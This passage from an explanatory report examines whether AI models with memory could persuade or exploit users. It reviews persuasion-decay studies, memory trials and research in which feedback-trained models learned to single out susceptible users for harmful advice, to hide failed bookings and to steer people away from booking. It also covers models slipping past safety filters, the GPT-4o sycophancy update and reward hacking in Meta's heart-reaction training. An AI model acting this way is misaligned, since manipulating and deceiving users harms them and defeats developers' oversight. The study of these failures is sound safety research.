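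AI also did better when money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. After a median of ten months, AI's effect among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The people in the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the size of the decline leaves little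 doubt that most of the effect had gone.

Opinions probably shift back quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later study, about a seventh remained after ten months, but almost none would have been left if the effect had kept shrinking at the first month's rate. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

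Such decay is a serious problem for a persuader who gets only one conversation, but less so for an assistant that someone uses every day. Suppose the user must decide in September whether to renew the coaching plan. If the results for political opinions carried over, a conversation ten months earlier would have little effect by then, while one on the day would have its full effect. The assistant would only need to bring up the subject again when the decision was due, not build up a larger effect over time. Its memory could supply the date and the argument that worked before.

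Decay also doesn't undo what someone has done. The charity already had the money by the time the effect on donations had disappeared. A user who buys the coaching plan on a bad evening may likewise change their mind after paying.

The follow-up did not test whether another conversation on the same subject would restore the effect, increase it or annoy people. In Kaptein and van Halteren's trial, reminders became less effective with repetition, so an assistant's second attempt may not work as well as its first. Studies such as *Tailored to you* (2026) follow people over a longer period.

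## What happens when people talk for days or weeks with an AI that remembers them?

Suppose the user in the coaching example has talked to the same assistant every day for a month and now follows its advice more readily than at first. Memory may be the reason, because the assistant can relate its advice to the user's job and sister. But the user has also grown used to the assistant, and might trust it just as much if it kept no memory between conversations. To separate the effect of memory from that of repeated exposure, researchers need a comparison group that talks just as often to an assistant without memory.

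People's experience with an AI can by itself affect how often they agree with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people agreed 90% of the time with language models that had a record of helping them, compared with 55% for models with a mixed record. This difference came from what people remembered about the model and did not depend on stored notes about them.

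Trials long enough to compare the two causes are rare. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that most research on AI and mental health still consists of single-session or short studies, and that in the few with follow-ups, earlier improvements shrank or disappeared.

### Five days of relationship advice

The most direct test of memory is *Tailored to you*, a trial by researchers at Google DeepMind. In it, 992 paid volunteers talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as boundaries with someone who drains them or a difficult conversation they needed to have.

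The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the control group, the model started afresh each day. In the memory group, the researchers updated a summary of all the earlier conversations every night and put it in the next day's prompt. They wanted the summary to include details such as someone's fond childhood memories of eating fondue, not just that they like fondue. In the survey group, the model received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's personality, recent life events, values and hobbies, but nothing from earlier conversations.

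In both personalised groups, the prompt instructed the model to use these details subtly and not to say that it had them. People in these groups still rated the model as more personalised than the control group did, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale with memory and 0.94 with the survey.

Memory made no detectable difference to any of the main outcomes, which the researchers had registered before the trial. They measured closeness by asking people to choose one of seven pictures of two circles, labelled "Self" and "Other", that overlap by different amounts. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session whether or not the model remembered anything. Averaged over the week, it was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey.

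After the last session, the researchers tested whether memory made people rely too much on the model. They asked participants to list uses for a paperclip and promised to pay for each physically possible use. An assistant offered 20 suggestions, half of them impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread or extending a wifi signal. The memory group accepted about as many impossible suggestions as the control group.

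| Registered outcome | Memory group minus control group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in closeness per session (1 to 7) | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | +0.12 | 0.20 |
| Growth per session in how intimate or deep the conversation felt (1 to 7) | +0.04 | 0.03 |
| Comfort asking the chatbot for advice (1 to 7) | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| Regret about sharing information (1 to 7) | +0.08 | 0.08 |

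All of these differences are smaller than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. Memory could still have an effect. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could miss smaller ones. Closeness could have grown up to about 0.09 points per session faster with memory than without it, which is more than half the ordinary rise. An effect of that size would matter if it continued for months.

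All three groups also came to see the model as more competent and useful, and found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with an AI. Memory can't explain these changes, because they were just as large without it. Repeated conversation is the most likely cause, but every group talked to an AI, so some of the change could have come from spending a week thinking about relationships. The figures also leave out the roughly one in ten people who dropped out of the trial, some of whom may have been losing interest in the model.

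### Three differences that need caution

The researchers also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to count each person's disclosures, an outcome they had not registered in advance. A disclosure was a separate feeling, opinion, experience or fact that people shared about themselves. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by about 0.26 in the memory group. The extra 0.10 per session would add about 0.4 disclosures by the fifth conversation and corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 0.08, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The increase was mainly in opinions and personal experiences. Over the week, the memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation and the control group 3.04, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

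Memory might also have made people more willing to accept good suggestions. In the paperclip task, the memory group used about half a suggestion more out of a possible ten (*d* = 0.17). But the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and showed everyone the same ones, so the result isn't evidence of how people respond to advice based on what they have disclosed. Accepting a good suggestion is also hardly a sign of undue influence.

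The largest of the three differences was in the opposite direction. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to act on the model's advice than people in the control group, by 0.34 points out of 7 (*d* = −0.35).

The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. The researchers tested about a dozen unregistered outcomes. If memory affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be

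$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%.$$

One simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.004. Only the lower willingness to act on advice would pass that threshold, with a p-value of 0.003. The p-values were 0.011 for the growth in disclosures and 0.027 for good suggestions. The researchers used a similar but less strict correction for the registered outcomes and left the others uncorrected.

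Memory can't have caused that difference, because the model had no memories to use in the first session. But the prompts for both personalised groups, unlike the control prompt, included instructions to avoid generic replies and to match the person's tone and emotional intensity. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the gap. They also suggest that people dislike advice from a model that seems to know them too soon, which might apply to the survey group but hardly to people the model had no information about.

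By the trial's estimates, the memory group was still about a quarter of a point behind the control group on day five, so advice from the model with memory was never more welcome than advice from the model without it. The instructions also differed on every other day, so even the faster growth in disclosures may not be due to memory. A better control group would have had the same instructions as the memory group but an empty summary.

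### Four weeks with a friendlier model

A longer trial also found little effect of memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional subjects, and the other half UK policy. Separately, half had a model with summaries of their earlier conversations, including their emotions and the advice it had given them.

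The researchers also varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user through behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived through things or showing personal interest. They set this behaviour at five levels by adding a fixed pattern to the network's activations or subtracting it. Participants couldn't easily undo the change by asking the model to act differently.

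People could tell whether the model had memory. When asked whether it seemed to remember their earlier conversations, their ratings averaged 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional or social health. It did move their ratings of the model 3.0 points from "tool" towards "friend" on a 100-point scale, and it raised their ratings of how conscious AI in general seems by 4.5 points.

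Relationship-seeking had larger effects. Models that sought a relationship seemed 14.5 points more like a friend than models that avoided one. Their users also felt 10.3 points better understood, 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Moderate relationship-seeking had the strongest effects, and too much put people off.

A relationship-seeking model also seemed to remember more than it did. Even among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one rated its memory 13.2 points higher than the others did. A company may therefore be able to make customers feel somewhat known through a friendly manner, without storing any information about them.

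In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. People also grew sadder over the month about their conversations ending, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as liking the model less over time while growing sadder about parting from it. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

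People's sense of being understood also fell by an average of 1.7 points per week. In the DeepMind trial, closeness was still rising on day five. The two trials used different measures and models, so they don't contradict each other, but the decline is a good reason not to assume that a five-day rise would continue for several months.

To study the effect of repeated exposure, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had only one conversation. At the end of each trial, participants could spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the model. Among people who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it once. This suggests that repetition builds attachment, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

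Kirk and colleagues also tested the model's influence on participants. Each week, participants talked with the model about moral dilemmas, about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether to keep taking part in the study. The researchers are saving those results for a separate paper, so the published findings show how memory affected people's feelings about the model but not whether memory made them easier to persuade.

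### A month of debates in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) tracked persuasion over four weekly conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each discussed climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large, keeping the same subject and model throughout. Before each conversation, they answered questions about their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion, how convinced they still were by their original arguments and how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating.

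The paper describes the resulting 3,080 conversations for other researchers to use and reports no results on opinion change. The researchers did not vary the model's memory, so the data can't show what effect memory has. It could still show whether someone who trusts the model more one week reports a larger change of opinion the next. But the conversations were more combative than everyday advice. The researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the user's first message, and cards on the screen encouraged users to challenge its replies. The participants were also the unusually persistent ones among the 2,644 people who registered.

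### Does being remembered make people disclose more?

According to social penetration theory, which Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, people become close by gradually revealing more about themselves. Their disclosures grow in breadth, covering more subjects in more detail, and in depth, becoming more intimate. Each disclosure brings the two people closer, and closeness makes the next one easier, for as long as the relationship seems worthwhile.

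If the same process works with an assistant, its memory could speed it up. For example, the user mentions their sister, the assistant asks about her the following week, and the user feels known and explains a long-running quarrel. The assistant then has more to bring up later. As this repeats, the assistant would gain potential leverage by learning more about the user's weak points without having to pry.

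Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, looked for this loop directly. They had 24 university students talk to a voice assistant for about five minutes a day over ten days. It searched earlier conversations before each reply and opened each session with something the student had told it before. After every session, the students rated how well it remembered them and how comfortable they were discussing personal matters with it. The researchers then tested whether feeling remembered in one session predicted comfort in the next:

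$$D_{i,t+1} = \alpha_i + \beta M_{i,t} + \rho D_{i,t} + \gamma s_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $D_{i,t}$ is student $i$'s comfort with disclosure in session $t$, and $M_{i,t}$ is how remembered the student felt. $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between students, $\rho$ accounts for comfort carrying over from one session to the next, and $\gamma$ accounts for a steady trend over the sessions $s_t$. The researchers estimated $\beta$ at 0.165, so a student who felt one point more remembered on Monday was about 0.17 points more comfortable with disclosure on Tuesday, on a seven-point scale. Comfort also predicted feeling remembered the next day, as the loop requires, but that estimate was much less certain and was not significant in a second version of the analysis.

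Every student had an assistant with memory, so the experiment can't show what effect memory had. The measure of feeling remembered also averaged two questions, one about whether the assistant remembered past conversations and one about whether it understood the student. Students felt more remembered after sessions they had enjoyed, even though the memory system stayed the same, so a run of good conversations could explain both ratings. The interviews do suggest that forgetting can harm the relationship. After the assistant forgot the name of their cat, one student stopped trying to build a relationship with it and treated the sessions more as speaking practice.

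Jo, Jeong and colleagues (2024) reported similar results in an earlier study of a health-monitoring chatbot. From 1,252 call logs and interviews with nine users, they concluded that long-term memory encouraged people to disclose more about their health but also raised privacy concerns.

The best evidence on cause and effect is still the disclosure count in the DeepMind trial, because the trial randomly assigned who had a model with memory. The count fits the idea of a loop, but the effect was tiny and could be due to chance or to the different instructions. People in the memory group also didn't find their conversations any more intimate than the control group did. They may have disclosed slightly more without noticing, which would be worrying, or memory may not have affected how much they disclosed.

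People can also open up more over time for reasons unrelated to memory. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, those who discussed emotional subjects were 4.2 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts after the first week than those who discussed policy, and 9.3 points more comfortable after the fourth. Half of each group used a model without memory. A chatbot's style may matter too. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) cites evidence that a more formal style can encourage people to disclose more when discussing healthcare.

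If memory led people to disclose more and more, their later conversations should contain more disclosure than their earlier ones. Zaman and Garimella found no such increase among the ChatGPT users they studied, but this is weak evidence against a self-reinforcing loop because some of those users may not have had memory switched on. Memory may encourage slightly more disclosure, but a self-reinforcing loop is unproven. An assistant can learn a great deal without one, since people in the four-week trial already rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average.

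### Paid volunteers and a model with nothing to sell

A five-day study can show how people react to being remembered, but not what happens after an assistant has talked with them throughout a divorce or a change of job. Longer studies have tended to be small. In *MemUse* (2026), 40 people used assistants with different kinds of memory for four months and rated 1,872 sessions. They had agreed to let the researchers publish their conversations, and the researchers told them to share only what they would be comfortable making public. This was a sensible precaution, but it leaves out the secrets that would give an assistant the most leverage.

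Payment changes people's behaviour as well. In the DeepMind trial, participants came back every day partly because they would otherwise lose a bonus, and they discussed subjects the researchers had set, so the trial didn't capture people turning to an assistant after a bad day. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) raises the question of how closely such controlled conversations resemble people's relationships with their own AI companions. Observing real users would avoid this problem, but people who like confiding in an assistant may also be more likely to leave its memory on. Random assignment rules out that explanation for any link between memory and confiding.

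The most important limit of the DeepMind trial is that its model was given no goal that exploiting people would serve. The researchers instructed it to help people explore the day's subject and to let them lead the conversation. When it made conversations needlessly emotional in a pilot, they changed its instructions to prevent this. The trial therefore tested the effects of memory in an assistant set up to help. Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agents show how much an assistant's aim can matter.

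To measure leverage, researchers would have to vary both memory and the assistant's aim. In the coaching example, they would need four groups of users, because the assistant could have memory or not and could be told to sell the £40 plan or not. Suppose memory raised the share of users who bought the plan by ten percentage points when the assistant was told to sell it, and by two when it wasn't. The extra eight points would be the leverage that memory gave the seller. Kirk and colleagues' unpublished charity task may provide part of this measurement, because people discussed donating real money with a model that either remembered them or didn't.

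## Why might an assistant learn to exploit users without being told to?

In the coaching example, a company tells the assistant what to sell, but an assistant could also learn to exploit people's weak points without being given a sales target. Developers train assistants partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. If the rating depends on whether users approve, return or stay longer, training strengthens whatever behavior gets those results. With most people that is probably good help, but with some it may be flattery or encouragement to do something harmful.

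User approval is a poor measure of advice when the harm comes later. Suppose a user wants to send an angry resignation letter at midnight. They may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their courage and a thumbs-down to one that suggests waiting until morning. The training data includes the thumbs-up but not the regret they feel a month later.

Rewarding time spent has a similar problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that in real chat logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send or prompt such messages. But if the messages hold people's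 attention, training that rewards conversation length would make them more common.

### When does it pay to treat some users differently?

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an exploitative reply gets a thumbs-up from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of everyone else, while sound advice gets one from 50% of susceptible users and 60% of the others. If $p$ is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, the exploitative reply earns more approval when

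$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) > 0.5p + 0.6(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 56%.

If only 2% of users are susceptible and the model can't identify them, exploitation earns an approval rate of about 12%, compared with 60% for sound advice. If the model can identify them, the strategy that earns the most approval is to exploit the 2% and advise everyone else well. Average approval then rises from 59.8% to 60.6%. The developer would see a slightly more popular model, and hardly any of its conversations would look wrong.

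Stored notes can give a model the information it needs for this strategy. They also make users' ratings riskier to train on than those of paid annotators. The model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

### An experiment with simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn this strategy in training without being told to. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and created four settings with about 128,000 opening situations.

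| Setting | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drinking or gambling | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the failure | Pretend the booking worked, or put the user off booking |
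| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Language models played the users. After each conversation of one or two turns, one of these models rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from examples labeled good or bad and doesn't need two answers to the same question. The retrained assistant held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

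Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, and at the start it behaved well in almost all conversations, except for some of those about action advice. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

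### How the model found susceptible users

In that first version, every user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic. In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues therefore divided users into "gameable" ones, who would reward encouragement of a harmful urge, and others who would reward sound advice. The prompt included notes labelled "AI Memory" on the user's job, history, habits of thought and character. These notes described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

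The model learned to encourage harmful urges only in the gameable users, even when they were just 2% of the population. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a post about the study, reports that the model treated these users about as badly at 2% as at higher shares, and argues that the number of susceptible people in the training data matters more than their share. If so, a popular assistant's large user base makes the problem worse, because 2% of a hundred million people is two million.

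The researchers also gave the same fictional man two sets of character traits. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week at work. When the notes said he depended too much on the chatbot, the model told him to take the dose. When they said he was willing to look at what his addiction had done to his family, the model planned to warn him about relapsing and suggest other ways to cope.

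In this test, the model had to write out its reasoning before it replied. In the harmful case, its reasoning included validating the man's beliefs to "keep him coming back to therapy", although the training had never rewarded return visits. More often, the model justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its answer, so this is weak evidence of a plan. But it suggests that a model asked to explain itself may give a sincere-sounding excuse.

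One could object that the word "gullible" practically told the model whom to exploit. To test this, the researchers tried other ways of distinguishing the two groups, this time with half the users gameable:

- **Favourite colour.** The notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue things, such as a lucky red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned to target the people who liked red, and learned it faster than in the original version. The researchers suggest that a description like "gullible" had made it more careful at first.
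- **No notes.** The model had to rely on how the user wrote. When the messages made the difference fairly clear, it again learned faster than with the original notes. When the difference was subtle, it struggled in conversations of one turn but not in conversations of two.
- **Identical openings.** There were no differences until the user replied, so the model had to find out by talking. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

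In the last version, the ratings alone had taught the model a simple form of adaptive multi-turn exploitation, but it made many mistakes. If only 2% of users were gameable and the error rates stayed the same, the model would behave harmfully with about 13 other people for every gameable one. It would lose approval as a result, so training would probably make it more cautious. Clear notes remove most of the difficulty of telling which users are gameable.

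### Why safety training and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the models' scores on public tests of toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice), so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved. The therapy model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on the tests as it had before training, because the test questions don't include the notes that trigger the bad behaviour.

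The second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. It helped in some settings, but in booking assistance and action advice the filter missed subtle steering, even though its instructions for bookings explained that hiding an error from the user was deceptive. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Users would have discovered the lie when they reached the airport, but they might never realize that the assistant had steered them away from booking.

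In therapy talk and political questions, the model became harmful even though the filter had removed most of the harmful examples. The remaining conversations were borderline, but the slightly worse ones still tended to get better ratings. The researchers think the model learned from this pattern to behave worse, and went further than any example it had seen. If they are right, a developer would have to remove the unacceptable replies and also check which of two acceptable replies gets the higher rating.

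### How much does a simulation show?

The simulated ratings are the study's biggest weakness. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward bad advice, so the study can't show how often real people do. They also acknowledge that booking tools don't always fail and that harmful choices don't reliably lead to pleasant experiences. They reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such ratings. That seems right, since plenty of people like being told to do what they already want to do. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human evaluators' ratings led models to mislead the evaluators about whether answers were correct.

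With the made-up approval rates above and 2% of users susceptible, a note would have to be about 61 times as common among susceptible people as among others before exploiting everyone with that note earned more approval than exploiting no one. Williams and colleagues wrote their notes to separate the two groups, so the notes probably met that standard. Real notes often omit or distort what someone meant, and few would be so revealing on their own. The researchers used notes partly as a substitute for what a model could learn from a very long conversation, which is reasonable, but they didn't test long conversations. Training on up to ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over training on one or two.

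Their model was also small and is now old. Training had similar effects on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but even those are far smaller than today's leading models. In the closest follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of three of the four settings. Half of the simulated users in each setting were gameable, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others.

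In therapy talk, larger models were much less exploitative (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but in action advice and political questions they were more exploitative (0.81 and 0.72). The researchers then gradually made action advice more like therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the link between size and harm. The pattern reversed only once the notes stated the user's vulnerability outright and the user's writing style no longer revealed it. Larger models seem to take more care when told that someone is vulnerable, but they also seem better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. This is worrying for general-purpose assistants, because people don't usually say that they are easily led.

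Eshuijs and colleagues also found evidence that earlier safety training may protect models from learning to exploit users. In therapy talk, models without safety training became highly exploitative, while similarly sized models with it showed little or no exploitation. The study's training method generated five replies to the same message and strengthened the better ones, so a model could learn a harmful reply only if it produced one. The KTO method, by contrast, took the ten best conversations out of 160, which allowed a rare harmful reply into the training data. Models could also earn better ratings harmlessly, for instance by asking the user a question. But the models were mostly older than Llama-3-8B, and the simulated ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model used to check them.

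Training on an audience's approval can also increase deception even when the model has no information about individuals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Problems such as misleading claims or disinformation became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most increases were small in absolute terms (misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%), and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the originals in 520 of 925 cases, so at least some of what the model learned from simulated customers worked on people.

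Evidence about leading models is less direct, because it concerns loopholes in tasks rather than the exploitation of people. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested sometimes exploited flaws in how tasks were scored. It also compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that they exploited these flaws between 32% and 170% more often afterwards. This shows that reinforcement learning can make capable models better at finding loopholes in tasks.

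### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company saw that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

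The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

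Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' reactions over the experts' unease. The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal problems caused by pleasing users.

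OpenAI reported that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. Researchers have since used benchmarks to test whether it does.

The episode shows that training on real users' ratings can contribute to harmful behaviour in a major product. It doesn't show that GPT-4o targeted susceptible people. The fault was obvious partly because so many users encountered it, and it would have been much harder to catch if the model had behaved this way with only 2% of users.

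In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users soon regret an assistant's advice, but less when they have come to depend on the assistant and are happy with it. OpenAI later added that it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

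### What developers disclose about training on feedback and engagement

Meta has published the most detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training its assistant to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. They used a million examples to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety.

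In a live test, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals.

The model also learned to exploit the reward by saying goodbye unprompted, since users often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Which bad habit a model learns depends a great deal on what the developer measures. A reward for time spent would have discouraged the goodbyes, but it might have encouraged the model to keep users from leaving, since *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that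 manipulative farewells can keep people talking for longer than they intended.

Meta has also trained models for engagement directly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was to increase both how regularly people use the characters and how much those users engage with them. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much those users engaged. The main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. The researchers also predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to select training examples. They say that how best to use such signals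 in reinforcement learning is an open question.

Other companies had done this earlier. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Chai Research, a companion chatbot company, described training for engagement with millions of users.

These disclosures mostly report averages over all users, or over types of conversation. A developer checking for targeted exploitation would need to compare how the model treats different kinds of people. Ideally, they would change the stored notes and keep the user's message the same, as Williams and colleagues did with the man who was trying to stay off methamphetamine. The heart-reaction model received up to ten turns of conversation along with each reply, which can contain clues about whether the user is lonely or wants approval. Han and colleagues at Meta found that its main effect on the assistant was a more cheerful tone, but they warn that inspecting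 replies by hand can miss subtler changes.

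## How far do current memory features enable this kind of influence?

Training may give an assistant a reason to exploit people, but the assistant also needs the means, which depend on the product. To sell the coaching plan on the night of an awful meeting, it would need intimate information, such as the user's fear of losing their job. A record of how the user had reacted to earlier appeals would help, as would some knowledge of their current mood. If the user didn't write that night, the assistant would need a way to start the conversation itself. It would also need an aim that differs from the user's interest.

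### ChatGPT's memory: from a list to a profile

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version launched in April 2024 and kept a list of "saved memories", which ChatGPT wrote during conversations. It relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. ChatGPT forgot whatever wasn't on the list. Entries also went out of date, so the list could still show the user as about to leave long after the trip.

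In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats and selects what to keep. ChatGPT could now remember details that came up in conversation without being asked to. Willison (2025) noted that it could behave as if it recalled earlier conversations, and that the feature began to reach free accounts on 3 June 2025. For about a year, dreaming ran alongside the list of saved memories because it wasn't good enough to work alone.

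The third version, which OpenAI began to roll out in June 2026, relies on an improved form of dreaming. It combines information from many conversations and updates the result over time. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went in July 2026. Paying users in the United States got it first. OpenAI had cut the computing power it needed about fivefold, which made it practical to offer to free users.

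This update reduces a problem with the notes in the coaching example, where a fear from March influenced an answer in September whether or not the user still had it. An up-to-date profile should lead to better advice, but it would also help a persuader see which fears were still current. OpenAI tested whether the new system recalls facts, follows preferences and accounts for the passage of time, and reports improvements in all three. Those tests measure whether ChatGPT uses stored information correctly, and an assistant could pass them while using the same information to sell something.

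ChatGPT can also draw on more than its conversations. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* add that users have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar since 27 October 2026. Unlike chats, email contains things that the user never chose to tell the assistant. For example, the inbox of the user in the coaching example would contain the letter from the personnel department even if the user might never mention it.

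ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The list of sources that may appear below a personalised answer can also be incomplete. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can easily spot and delete a wrong fact they stated themselves, but that a wrong assumption the system made is much harder to notice. A user could have found "User tends to overreact" in the old memory list and removed it, but in the new system the same impression might affect answers without appearing in the summary.

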